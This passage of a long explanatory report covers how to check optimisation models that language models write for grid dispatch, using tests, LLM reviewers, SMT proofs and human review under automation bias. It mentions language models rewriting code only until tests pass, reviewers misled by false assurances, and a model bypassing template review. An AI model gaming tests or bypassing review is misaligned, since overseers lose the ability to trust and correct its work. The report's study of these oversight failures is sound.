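| Remaining risk after a pass | 4.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% |

The 5% rule catches the most faults, but it also rejects more than half of the correct formulations. A pass under it is therefore weaker evidence that a formulation is correct than a pass under Li and Hai's tests with a declared structure. Only about one in eight of the rule's warnings points to a real fault, and a planner who investigates several false alarms in a row may start to ignore the warnings.

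These figures depend on the deliberate errors resembling the ones that language models make, and nobody has established that they do. d also differs between faults. Without a declared structure, Li and Hai's tests catch no missing constraints, so passing them does not change the risk that a constraint is missing.

Adding more tests helps only if they catch different faults. Two sets of tests that each catch 56% would together catch about 81% if their misses were unrelated. But if both rely on the same list of rules, and that list omits the line limit, both will miss the limit.

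Passing a test is also weaker evidence that the code is correct if the language model sees which tests failed and rewrites the code until they pass. The rewrite may fix the fault, or it may only stop the tests from failing, much as ReLoop's repairs removed crashes without making more of the answers correct. The planner should therefore withhold a few tests from the language model, such as two or three forbidden plans, and run them only on the final version.

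## Automated reviewers and formal proofs

Testing a formulation shows a planner only its outputs, whereas software can also examine the formulation itself. A second language model can look for faults in it, and a logic program can prove that two versions of it are equivalent. Both can check a large formulation far faster than a person can, but neither can detect a power line that is missing from the request.

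### Language models as reviewers

Li, Guo and colleagues built a reviewer, OptArgus, around their 83 error types. It receives the request, the formulation and the code. A language model acting as conductor decides which of four specialists should examine them. The specialists are also language models, with separate instructions for objectives, variables, constraints and implementation. The conductor can ask a second specialist to check a finding. A fixed procedure then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings. If there are none, OptArgus reports no fault.

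The team compared OptArgus with a single reviewer that received the same material and list of errors in one prompt. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Test | Single reviewer | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct models: reported no fault | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 models with one inserted error: named the right family first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| The same 1,266 models: named the exact error type first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
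| 6,292 real outputs: F1 for detecting errors | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The largest gain is in false alarms. The single reviewer flagged about 250 of the 484 correct models, and OptArgus flagged about 71.

F1 equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty and recall (R) is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags. About a third of the real outputs contained an error, so a reviewer that flagged every output would have a precision of about 0.33, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.50. The single reviewer scored barely higher. If OptArgus's precision and recall were equal, it missed nearly four in ten faulty outputs, and nearly four in ten of its flags were false. Newer language models would probably do better. On these figures, OptArgus's flags can show a specialist where to look, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a formulation is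 correct.

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models for each of two checks. In the structure check, one language model describes the finished formulation in words, and the other compares this description with the structure it expects from the request. In the solution check, one language model explains the solver's plan in everyday terms, and the other looks for anything absurd. In one example, the plan was to close a warehouse and still ship 90 units from it, because the formulation did not require a warehouse to be open to ship goods.

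The table shows how well the two checks, using the older GPT-4o-mini, handled errors that language models had made.

| Error | Structure: precision | Structure: recall | Solution: precision | Solution: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Constraint | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Objective | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Wrong number | – | – | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The structure check performed worst on constraint errors. It missed a third of them, and a quarter of its warnings about constraints were false.

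The structure check did worse when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran it on 7,867 pairs of written mathematics and code that they had proved equivalent. It flagged 4,576 pairs (58.2%). Some flags may have been right, because mathematics and code can match each other and still misrepresent the request. But only about 3,300 pairs gave a wrong answer, so at least about 1,300 of the flagged pairs gave the right one.

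A reviewer's instructions can matter a great deal. In the same study, a language model twice compared 1,452 formulations and their best plans with the original requests, once with instructions to give an overall judgement and once with instructions to quote the sentence behind each constraint and compare every number. The last row is calculated from the study's counts.

| | Overall judgement | Line by line |
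|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 576 wrong answers | 11 (2%) | 410 (71%) |
| Flagged, of 876 right answers | 9 (1%) | 373 (43%) |
| Wrong share of the answers that passed | 39.5% | 24.8% |

Before any review, 39.7% of the answers were wrong, and answers that passed the overall judgement were almost as likely to be wrong. A planner who asks a chatbot "Is this model right?" is asking for this kind of overall judgement. The line-by-line review caught far more errors, but nearly half of its warnings were false.

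Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriVAL*, start the review earlier, before their system writes any mathematics. A language model first lists the facts in the request, any ambiguities that could affect the formulation, and the interpretation it has chosen for each. Another step checks this list, and later steps check the formulation and the code. The system settles the ambiguities without asking the user. It would be better to show the list to the planner, who can easily correct an entry such as "the five repair days need not be consecutive".

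### Simpler questions for the reviewer

A language model may judge one concrete plan more reliably than a page of constraints. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to produce such plans. For each constraint in a generated program, the solver looks for a plan that satisfies it with room to spare, one exactly at the limit and one that breaks it. A language model then judges whether each plan is acceptable given the request.

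In one example, a faulty program divided a timber company's storage capacity by 10,000, which left room for only 20 units of stock. The solver can produce plans with 19, 20 and 21 units. All three satisfy the request, but the plan with 21 units breaks the program's limit, and this mismatch exposes the error. Other questions hide one value in the solver's best plan, which the language model must work out. If the program counts the storage cost twice, the language model's total will differ from the solver's.

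VeriSimpl generates up to ten programs and picks the one that does best on these questions. When a program passes every check, the system can signal high confidence. Averaged over four sets of problems, 91.5% of the GPT-4o programs with this signal were correct, compared with 65.5% of all its answers, but the signal covered only about a third of the correct answers. With DeepSeek's R1, 78.5% of the programs with the signal were correct. Going by the reported rates, GPT-4o's signal appeared 12 times on the 96 industrial problems and was wrong twice. The signal is useful for deciding which formulations a specialist should read first, but too unreliable to replace the specialist for a generation schedule.

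The questions about limits come from the program's constraints, so none covers a line limit that the program omits. The language model might still detect the omission if a plan made for another constraint put 100 MW on the line and the request gave the line's rating.

### Errors that the writer and the reviewer share

When VeriSimpl passed a wrong program, it was usually because the language model had misread the request the same way when writing the program and when checking it. In one shift-scheduling problem, it misinterpreted "start time" both times, so the wrong program passed every check.

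An automated reviewer can be much less useful when it misreads requests in the same way as the model it checks. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of faults, so that it would miss 20 of 100 faulty formulations. If 50 of the 100 come from misreadings it shares, it misses all of those and 10 of the others, or 60 in total. A reviewer from a different developer may share fewer misreadings, but it reads the same request and so can still share some.

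A reviewer can also be misled by errors from other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The code contained enough information to disprove both kinds.

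Across 11 model configurations and 16,572 reviews, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly. During normal reviews, one model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually identify a false assurance, but it often did not check the claim during a normal review.

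Telling the reviewer to treat assurances as unverified raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain on new code was only about 8 points and was not significant. Checking each claim in a separate step, then showing the reviewer which claims the code contradicted, worked better. It raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed code with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's 6-point gain was not significant.

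The study did not cover optimisation, but the same could easily happen there. If an earlier step attached the note "line limit checked" to the dispatch code, the reviewer may not look for the limit. It is safer to leave out such notes and ask the reviewer to quote the code that sets the limit.

### Proving that two versions match

ORSMT, the system that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues developed, compares the written mathematics with the constraints that the code actually gives the solver. It uses an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories), a logic program that either finds values meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exist. ORSMT puts both versions into the same exact form and asks three questions:

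1. Is there a plan that the mathematics allows and the code forbids?
2. Is there a plan that the code allows and the mathematics forbids?
3. Are there two plans that the mathematics and the code rank differently?

If all three answers are no, and at least one plan is possible, the two versions accept the same plans and prefer the same ones. If any answer is yes, the logic solver returns an example.

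Suppose the written mathematics for the dispatch problem limits the line to 70 MW, but the code omits the limit. At a demand of 100 MW, the second question might produce a plan that takes 100 MW from plant A and nothing from plant B. A planner can see what is wrong without reading any algebra.

The proof covers every possible plan, but only for one set of data. At a demand of 60 MW, plant A never has to supply more than 60 MW, so the line limit rules out no plans. The logic solver would correctly report that the two versions match, although the code still lacks the limit. Organisations that rely on these proofs should repeat them whenever the data change.

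Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe a case that had passed ReLoop's tests, in which the problem was to decide how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited wood and steel. The mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, and the code required the reverse. The best plan was to make 89 trains and nothing else, which satisfied both rules, so the code's answer matched the reference value. The logic solver proved that the two versions differed by finding that making one plane and nothing else satisfied the mathematics but not the code. Deciding which version was right still required checking them against the request.

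### Matching is not the same as being correct

The team applied ORSMT to 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models. When the mathematics and code differed, or one of them was missing or unusable, the system could rebuild one from the other. It also used language models to propose revisions. The last row is calculated from the study's counts.

| | Before repair | After repair |
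|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code match | 43.2% | 88.2% |
| They match and the answer is correct | 25.2% | 40.2% |
| Correct share of the matching outputs | 58.3% | 45.5% |

Repair more than doubled the number of matching outputs, but it also made a match weaker evidence of a correct answer. Just rebuilding the program from the written mathematics, without using a language model, nearly doubled the number of matches. A program rebuilt this way automatically matches the mathematics, even where the mathematics is wrong.

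One problem was to find the cheapest mix of four tour packages, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality standards. The mathematics and the code differed on one capacity limit, but both left out the quality standards, so the cheapest plan was to buy nothing. Making the two versions match did not change this. After the researchers added the quality standards from the request, the cheapest plan cost 16,300.

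ORSMT can also compare a formulation with the request, but only after someone has turned the request's rules into formal statements. For "the line carries at most 70 MW", the logic solver would search for any plan that the code allows but that puts more than 70 MW on the line. This is stronger than testing one forbidden plan because it covers every plan that breaks the rule. But if a rule is translated incorrectly, the proof doesn't show that the code follows the original request.

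The method covers problems with linear constraints and a linear objective, whose variables can be fractions, whole numbers or on/off choices. It can also rewrite some products exactly in linear form, such as an on/off choice multiplied by a bounded quantity. It therefore covers economic dispatch and many unit commitment problems, but not the full equations for voltages and alternating current.

Problem size is another limit. With ten seconds for each problem, ORSMT reached a decision on 94.6% of 3,034 benchmark problems, but on only four of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints. A schedule for a large grid can have many more constraints than that.

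### What SOVER certifies

SOVER, by Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, checks a rewritten formulation against one that people already trust. A grid operator might use it after a language model has rewritten a tested formulation for different software. For linear problems, including those with whole-number variables, SOVER proves that both versions allow the same plans and rank them in the same order, so they have the same best plans. It accepts a version that counts costs in cents instead of dollars, which a comparison of the best values would reject. It can also keep quantities such as demand as symbols, so one proof covers many sets of data.

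For continuous nonlinear problems, the guarantee holds only within a chosen numerical tolerance. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal tested this part on 150 pairs of formulations, including 50 that looked equivalent but were not. SOVER classified 149 correctly and got one wrong because the language model had not matched all the variables.

The proof depends on that matching. Suppose the rewritten dispatch formulation swaps all the data for plants A and B. If the language model matches A in each version with B in the other, the proof succeeds, because the two formulations are identical apart from the names. But a dispatcher who follows the names will order 70 MW from plant B, which can produce only 60. Someone who knows the plants should therefore read the list of matched variables. Reading it requires no knowledge of optimisation.

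### Disagreement as a warning

A planner who has no trusted formulation can ask for several independent ones and compare them. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (Straitouri, Kim and Tambe, 2026) proposes a way to choose which formulations to show a decision-maker. A language model writes many formulations and ranks them by how well they match the request. The method takes formulations from the top of the ranking until their combined probability of being generated reaches 1 − α, where the user chooses α.

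The method guarantees some candidates that people would rank highly if either the ranking or the generation matches human preferences. If the ranking matches, a portfolio of k formulations contains exactly the k that people would rank highest. If the language model is more likely to generate the formulations people prefer, and α is below one half, the portfolio contains more than (1 − 2α)/k of their top k. With α = 0.1 and k = 4, this means at least one of the top four. But people may prefer a formulation that is wrong, and all four could lack the line limit.

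The team tested the method on 25 written problems, generating 50 formulations for each. The worst formulation in a portfolio tended to score higher than the worst in a random selection of the same size. A language model scored the formulations, so the test does not show whether a person could pick the right one.

A non-expert would struggle to choose between four algebraic formulations but can compare the plans they produce. Suppose one formulation gives 70 MW from plant A and 30 MW from plant B at $2,900 an hour, and another gives 100 MW from A at $2,000. If both use the same data, different best costs mean that at least one formulation is wrong or that the request can be read in two ways. Different plans at the same cost may be tied. The planner can then force the other formulation to use the cheaper plan. The solver will report that this is infeasible, and a tool such as OptiChat can identify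 the line limit as the reason.

The planner should not simply take the majority answer, since most of the formulations may share the same omission. The cheapest answer is an even worse choice, because leaving out a constraint tends to lower the cost. Comparing the plans at several levels of demand is also worthwhile.

Using different language models should make the comparison more informative. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement between models reveals uncertainty that repeated answers from one model do not. If five formulations each had an independent 10% chance of omitting the line limit, all five would omit it only once in 100,000 cases. But if the request never mentions the line, all five will probably omit it, and their agreement will be misleading.

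### What a "verified" label should state

A successful check can encourage over-reliance. In the routing experiment by Liu, Marriott and colleagues, a display of the solver's progress led more people to trust the worse solver. A green "verified" label beside a plan could plausibly have a similar effect, especially on someone who can't judge what the software verified.

The word "equivalent" is also too vague. *ModelEquivBench* (2026) separates several questions it can cover, including whether two formulations allow the same plans, rank them in the same order and have the same best value. A dispatch formulation in dollars and one in cents allow the same plans and rank them in the same order, but their best values differ.

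A useful label therefore lists the two things the software compared, the data it used and the main thing it did not check. The labels for the dispatch example might read as follows.

| Check | Label |
|---|---|
| Language-model reviewer | No fault found when comparing each constraint with the request. In tests, this reviewer missed 29% of wrong answers. |
| Simplified questions | All questions passed. A rule missing from the formulation may not have had a question. |
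| Proof that mathematics and code match | Same plans and same ranking for today's data. Neither version checked against the request. |
| Proof against a trusted formulation | Same best plans as the version approved in March, if the variables match as listed. |
| Several generated formulations | Five formulations gave the same cost at 60, 100 and 130 MW. All five used the same request. |

If the logic solver runs out of time, the label should read "undecided", because the software has neither found a fault nor ruled one out. The software should also remove a label as soon as someone edits the formulation or loads data that the check did not cover.

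## Organising human review and approval

Test results and "verified" labels go to a person, who then decides whether to use the plan. This review does not by itself make the plan safer. Suppose a dispatcher receives the plan that overloads the line from plant A. The dispatcher has two minutes, cannot read the formulation, would need to open another program to find the line's rating, and would have to write a schedule by hand after rejecting this one. Under these conditions, the dispatcher will probably approve the plan.

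Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied cases from Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US air defence. They warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make even obvious errors, and propose reducing it through training, design and procedures. For a generated optimisation model, the review procedure must specify who reviews it, what they see first, how long they have, what happens if they refuse to approve it, and what the organisation records.

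### Who should review

Grid engineers and optimisation specialists tend to miss different faults. Suppose ten faulty formulations reach review, five with a missing rule and five with a coding error. An engineer catches 80% of the missing rules but no coding errors. A specialist catches 20% of the missing rules and 80% of the coding errors. If reviewers miss faults independently, an engineer and a specialist together miss 1.8 faults on average, two specialists miss 3.4, and two engineers miss 5.2.

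A second reviewer with the same task may add nothing. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Both members of a pair had to watch the same gauges, and the second also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Giving each reviewer a separate question is better. The engineer can sign that the list of rules is complete and the plan is workable, and the specialist can sign that the formulation and code follow the list.

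Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, describe a similar procedure at a large industrial company, where a language model drafts software design documents. The model has to mark gaps instead of filling them with plausible text, a program checks for references to components that do not exist, and people in two roles must approve each draft. Staff reported that first drafts took minutes instead of days, and that they spent more of their effort on checking. Eleven of the 13 people interviewed rejected output that nobody had reviewed, although one warned that polished drafts might tempt reviewers to skip the review. These opinions do not show how many errors the reviewers caught.

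### What reviewers see first

People should notice a bad automated answer more easily if they form their own view before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

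| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but participants without any AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Over all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The three designs did not differ significantly either, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait. Participants also had to choose a replacement ingredient, and when the researchers counted both choices together, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. Participants tended to like and trust the system less in the designs where they better resisted its errors. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited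 more from forcing.

Later experiments give weaker support. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, had 400 people answer difficult questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Everyone first answered alone, then answered again after receiving advice from GPT-4o. The table covers the law school questions on which the advice differed from the first answer. The last column is calculated from the reported rates.

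| What came with the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 66% | 56% |
| A reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 52% | 38% |
| An argument without a stated answer | 58% | 37% |

Even after deciding first, participants who received ordinary advice switched to the wrong answer more than half the time. Of the three measures, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it did not do so for the jars. Removing the stated answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars. On the law school questions, people's confidence also rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice.

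The reminder is easy to add, but it is unlikely to be enough. Bo and colleagues note that people may learn to ignore a fixed warning, and the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the two orders with 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own first scored 82%. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI gave good advice overall, so the trial mainly shows that deciding first can lower performance, and provides little evidence of how well it protects people from errors.

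The transcripts also suggested that when the AI received the physicians' answers, its supposedly independent analysis followed them. Planners should therefore not tell the language model what plan they expect until it has finished.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the effect of asking reviewers questions about an AI's plan instead of its answer. Their 214 participants reviewed plans for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. Some had to identify the assumptions behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who considered changes, but did not differ significantly from the control group. In a second analysis, which adjusted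 for differences between people and tasks, the ranking of the two question groups was reversed, and the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. The results are too inconsistent to recommend either kind of question.

Writing down an expected plan is still worth trying when it takes only a few minutes. For a demand of 100 MW, the planner might write "about 70 MW from A, 30 from B, near $2,900". A plan with 100 MW from A at $2,000 would conflict with those figures. For a grid with hundreds of plants, the planner could predict which lines will be full, which expensive plants will have to run, and whether the cost will be higher than yesterday's.

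### Time to review

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) formally models how AI assistance affects safety engineers who look for hazards in a design. The title refers to the way an AI's list of hazards narrows what reviewers think of. They search within its categories, spend most of their time checking the hazards it lists, and doubt those it leaves out. Managers may also cut the time for analysis because the AI produces a draft in minutes.

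In the paper's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the AI goes first and the engineer reviews its list under time pressure, they find:

```
0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

0.65             share the AI finds
0.35             share the AI misses
0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7  what remains of the engineer's ability after seeing the list
0.6              share of the usual time available
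0.85             share the engineer would find alone
```

The team therefore does worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer goes first and the AI then looks for gaps, the example gives 90%, but this assumes the engineer has full time. The table compares the two orders under the same conditions. Its last figure comes from applying the time cut to the paper's formula.

| Order | Full time | 40% less time |
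|---|---|---|
| AI first, engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer first, AI looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

Putting the engineer first has no advantage in this model if the organisation also cuts the time. In a third arrangement, three engineers and the AI work separately and find 88%. Nearly all of that comes from having three engineers, since the same formula without the AI also gives about 88%. Siddique chose all of these values for illustration and did not measure them, so the model can help find weak points in a procedure but not predict its error rate.

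*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists time limits, high workload and complex tasks among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, and warns that no measure reliably removes it. An organisation can set the minimum review time by giving reviewers formulations with known faults and measuring how long they take to find the faults. If a new formulation arrives too late for a review of that length, the operator should use the last approved version.

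### Refusing a plan

Reviewers also need a fallback for when they reject a schedule. If the alternative to a doubtful schedule is no schedule, they will be under pressure to approve it. The fallback might be the last approved formulation, run with today's data, or a cautious manual schedule, such as running plant B at full capacity. Managers have to accept the extra cost in advance and should not count it against the reviewer who rejected the schedule.

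The form should allow three answers: approve, reject and "I can't judge this". The last one sends the formulation to a specialist. Without it, a planner who does not understand a constraint has to guess or claim to have found a fault.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* points out that no software can anticipate every situation. Reviewers therefore need authority to depart from a plan even when they cannot prove that the formulation is wrong. But paying them for each rejection would encourage false alarms.

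### Accountability and training

Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in a simulated flight task that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test of 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. They made more errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared among students held accountable.

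Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots answer for their decisions every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have changed little, and the same may be true of grid operators.

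In Skitka's experiment, students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Students who were told that they must verify each instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Learning about the bias did not reduce omission errors, which matters for optimisation because a missing constraint produces no message for anyone to verify. Training should therefore also include practice on faulty examples from the planner's own field.

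### When a passed test makes the reviewer less careful

A test and a reviewer are often less effective together than their separate results suggest. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 generated formulations are wrong, a reviewer working alone catches half of the faults, and an automated test with no false alarms catches 56%. The 56% is the rate for core errors in Li and Hai's tests with a declared structure. The table shows what remains if the reviewer sees only the formulations that pass the test.

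| Procedure | Faulty formulations left |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 5.0 |
| Test alone | 4.4 |
| Test, then a reviewer who still catches half | 2.2 |
| Test, then a reviewer who catches only a tenth | 4.0 |

In the last row, the reviewer feels reassured by the word "passed" and catches only 0.44 of the 4.4 remaining faults. The organisation still pays for 94.4 reviews, or about 215 for each fault caught, compared with about 43 if the reviewer had stayed as careful as before. The drop in the share of faults caught, from a half to a tenth, is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for optimisation models.

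A weak test can be worse than no test. If all ten faults were missing constraints, Li and Hai's tests without a declared structure would detect none of them, and a reviewer reassured by the passing results would miss nine. Without the tests, the same reviewer would miss five.

Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the test results. Software can still reject formulations that fail the tests, as long as reviewers don't assume that those that pass are correct. It also helps to ask reviewers about something the tests can't check, such as whether the list of rules is complete.

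### Planted errors and records

An organisation can find out how attentive its reviewers are by planting faults in the work they check. Airport security software does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. For generated formulations, a specialist could take a correct formulation, remove a constraint or change a number, and send it for review with the others. Reviewers should know that planted faults exist but not where they are. The review software must block any plan produced from an altered formulation, so that nobody can carry it out if the reviewer misses the fault.

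If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. A few planted faults a year will therefore reveal only very poor performance. If the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, the results also help estimate how many real faults the reviewer missed. A reviewer who catches 60% and has found six real faults has probably checked code containing about ten, and missed about four.

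Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Faults are similarly rare for a reviewer whose generated formulations are mostly good, and planting some makes them more frequent. This is an inference from visual search, and reviewing the planted faults takes up working time.

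The organisation should also keep records that let someone check the review later.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Request, data, formulation, code and version of the language model | Which past plans a newly discovered fault affected |
| Reviewer's own rules and expected plan, with the time they saved them | Whether the reviewer formed a view before seeing the answer |
| Time spent on the review | Approvals too fast to include a real check |
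| Decision and reason | Reviewers who never reject anything, and recurring faults |
| Who proposed and who checked each constraint | Parts that only a language model has examined |

Siddique similarly notes that two hazard tables in a safety analysis can look identical even though engineers worked through one and only edited the other. The final document doesn't show this difference, so an assessor has to ask how the team produced it.

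### Keeping the ability to review

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, including stepping in when something goes wrong, but no longer practises the skills they require. Monitoring a system that usually works is also tiring. Operators may therefore need more training after automation than before.

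Generated formulations could weaken the skills of both optimisation specialists and grid engineers who no longer make schedules. Today's reviewers learned to spot faults by writing their own formulations. Junior specialists who only review generated ones may never learn to write one, and an organisation might not notice the loss of skill until its experienced staff retire.

Siddique suggests that an AI's influence on its reviewers may be strong at first, weaker once they learn its faults, and then stronger again as they become complacent. This too is a conjecture. If it is right, a successful review in the first year is weak evidence that reviews will still work in the fifth.

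Planners can keep some of their skill by making a schedule by hand one working day a month, or about 5% of their time, and comparing it with the generated one. Specialists can write some formulations from scratch.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

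These duties depend on whether the software counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A program that detects dangerous pressure in a water main would probably qualify, while one that only schedules pumping for when electricity is cheap might not. Software that schedules electricity generation is a less clear case, because the Act's definition of a safety component also includes one whose failure endangers people or property. Annex III does not list ordinary stock planning.

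Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A grid operator that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a safety component could therefore become responsible for its design and documentation as well as its use.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to these uses from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

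Transmission operators in North America must meet the mandatory standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation whatever software they use. They must assess whether the next day's planned operations would exceed the system's limits, and have a plan for any that would. They must also ensure that current conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes, and staff the control room with certified operators. These assessments can reveal an overloaded line before or soon after a schedule takes effect. But the standards concern the state of the grid, so a transmission operator can comply without anyone reading the formulation.

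In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance keeps people responsible for safety, advises against using language models for safety decisions, and calls for testing, human oversight and ways to fall back to safe operation. The guidance is not legally binding, but an operator could reasonably use it to decide which systems a generated plan may reach without a person's approval.

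### Alternatives to expert review of every model

If an optimisation specialist has to read every formulation, a manager may wait almost as long as before language models. This is a serious objection to requiring specialist review, since the managers with most to gain from language models are those who have no specialist. Reviewing a formulation is usually faster than writing one, but a small company may be unable to afford either. Three measures can reduce the expert work without removing it.

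An approved template is a formulation that a specialist writes or checks once, after which non-experts can change only certain numbers within set ranges. In the dispatch example, the planner could change demand and prices, and lower the line limit, but not raise it above 70 MW. If the specialist spends 20 hours on a template that serves 400 requests, that is three minutes of specialist time per request. Reading 400 separate formulations for an hour each would take 400 hours. The language model then chooses the template and fills in the numbers, and the planner can check both. A template does not help with a new kind of decision, and its owner has to review it again when the grid or business changes.

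In a trial run, the company keeps using its old method while the new code produces plans that nobody carries out. Staff compare the two each day and look for the reason behind every large saving. The trial has to include difficult conditions. If a fault affects the plan on 5% of days, and those days are unrelated, a 30-day trial has a 21% chance (0.95^30) of missing it. Running the code on data from past heatwaves and equipment failures is quicker than waiting for new ones. The company pays for both methods during the trial and gets none of the new code's savings.

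**Limits on how far a plan may depart from current practice.** Suppose a person must review any generated schedule that differs from an approved schedule for similar demand by more than 10 MW at any plant. The plan that takes 100 MW from plant A instead of 70 would then go to review automatically. The limit must refer to a fixed, approved schedule. If it were measured from the previous day's plan, plant A could go from 70 to 100 MW in three days without review. Such limits delay good changes, and they offer no protection if current practice is itself unsafe.

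A small wholesaler could use all three for routine orders and pay a specialist only for the template and for plans outside the limits. A grid operator could use them to shorten the review of a next-day schedule, but would still need an engineer to examine each plan and a specialist to approve any new constraint. When a request does not fit a template, the software should alert the planner and send the request to the specialist. A language model that wrote a new formulation without alerting anyone would bypass the review that made the template safe to use.
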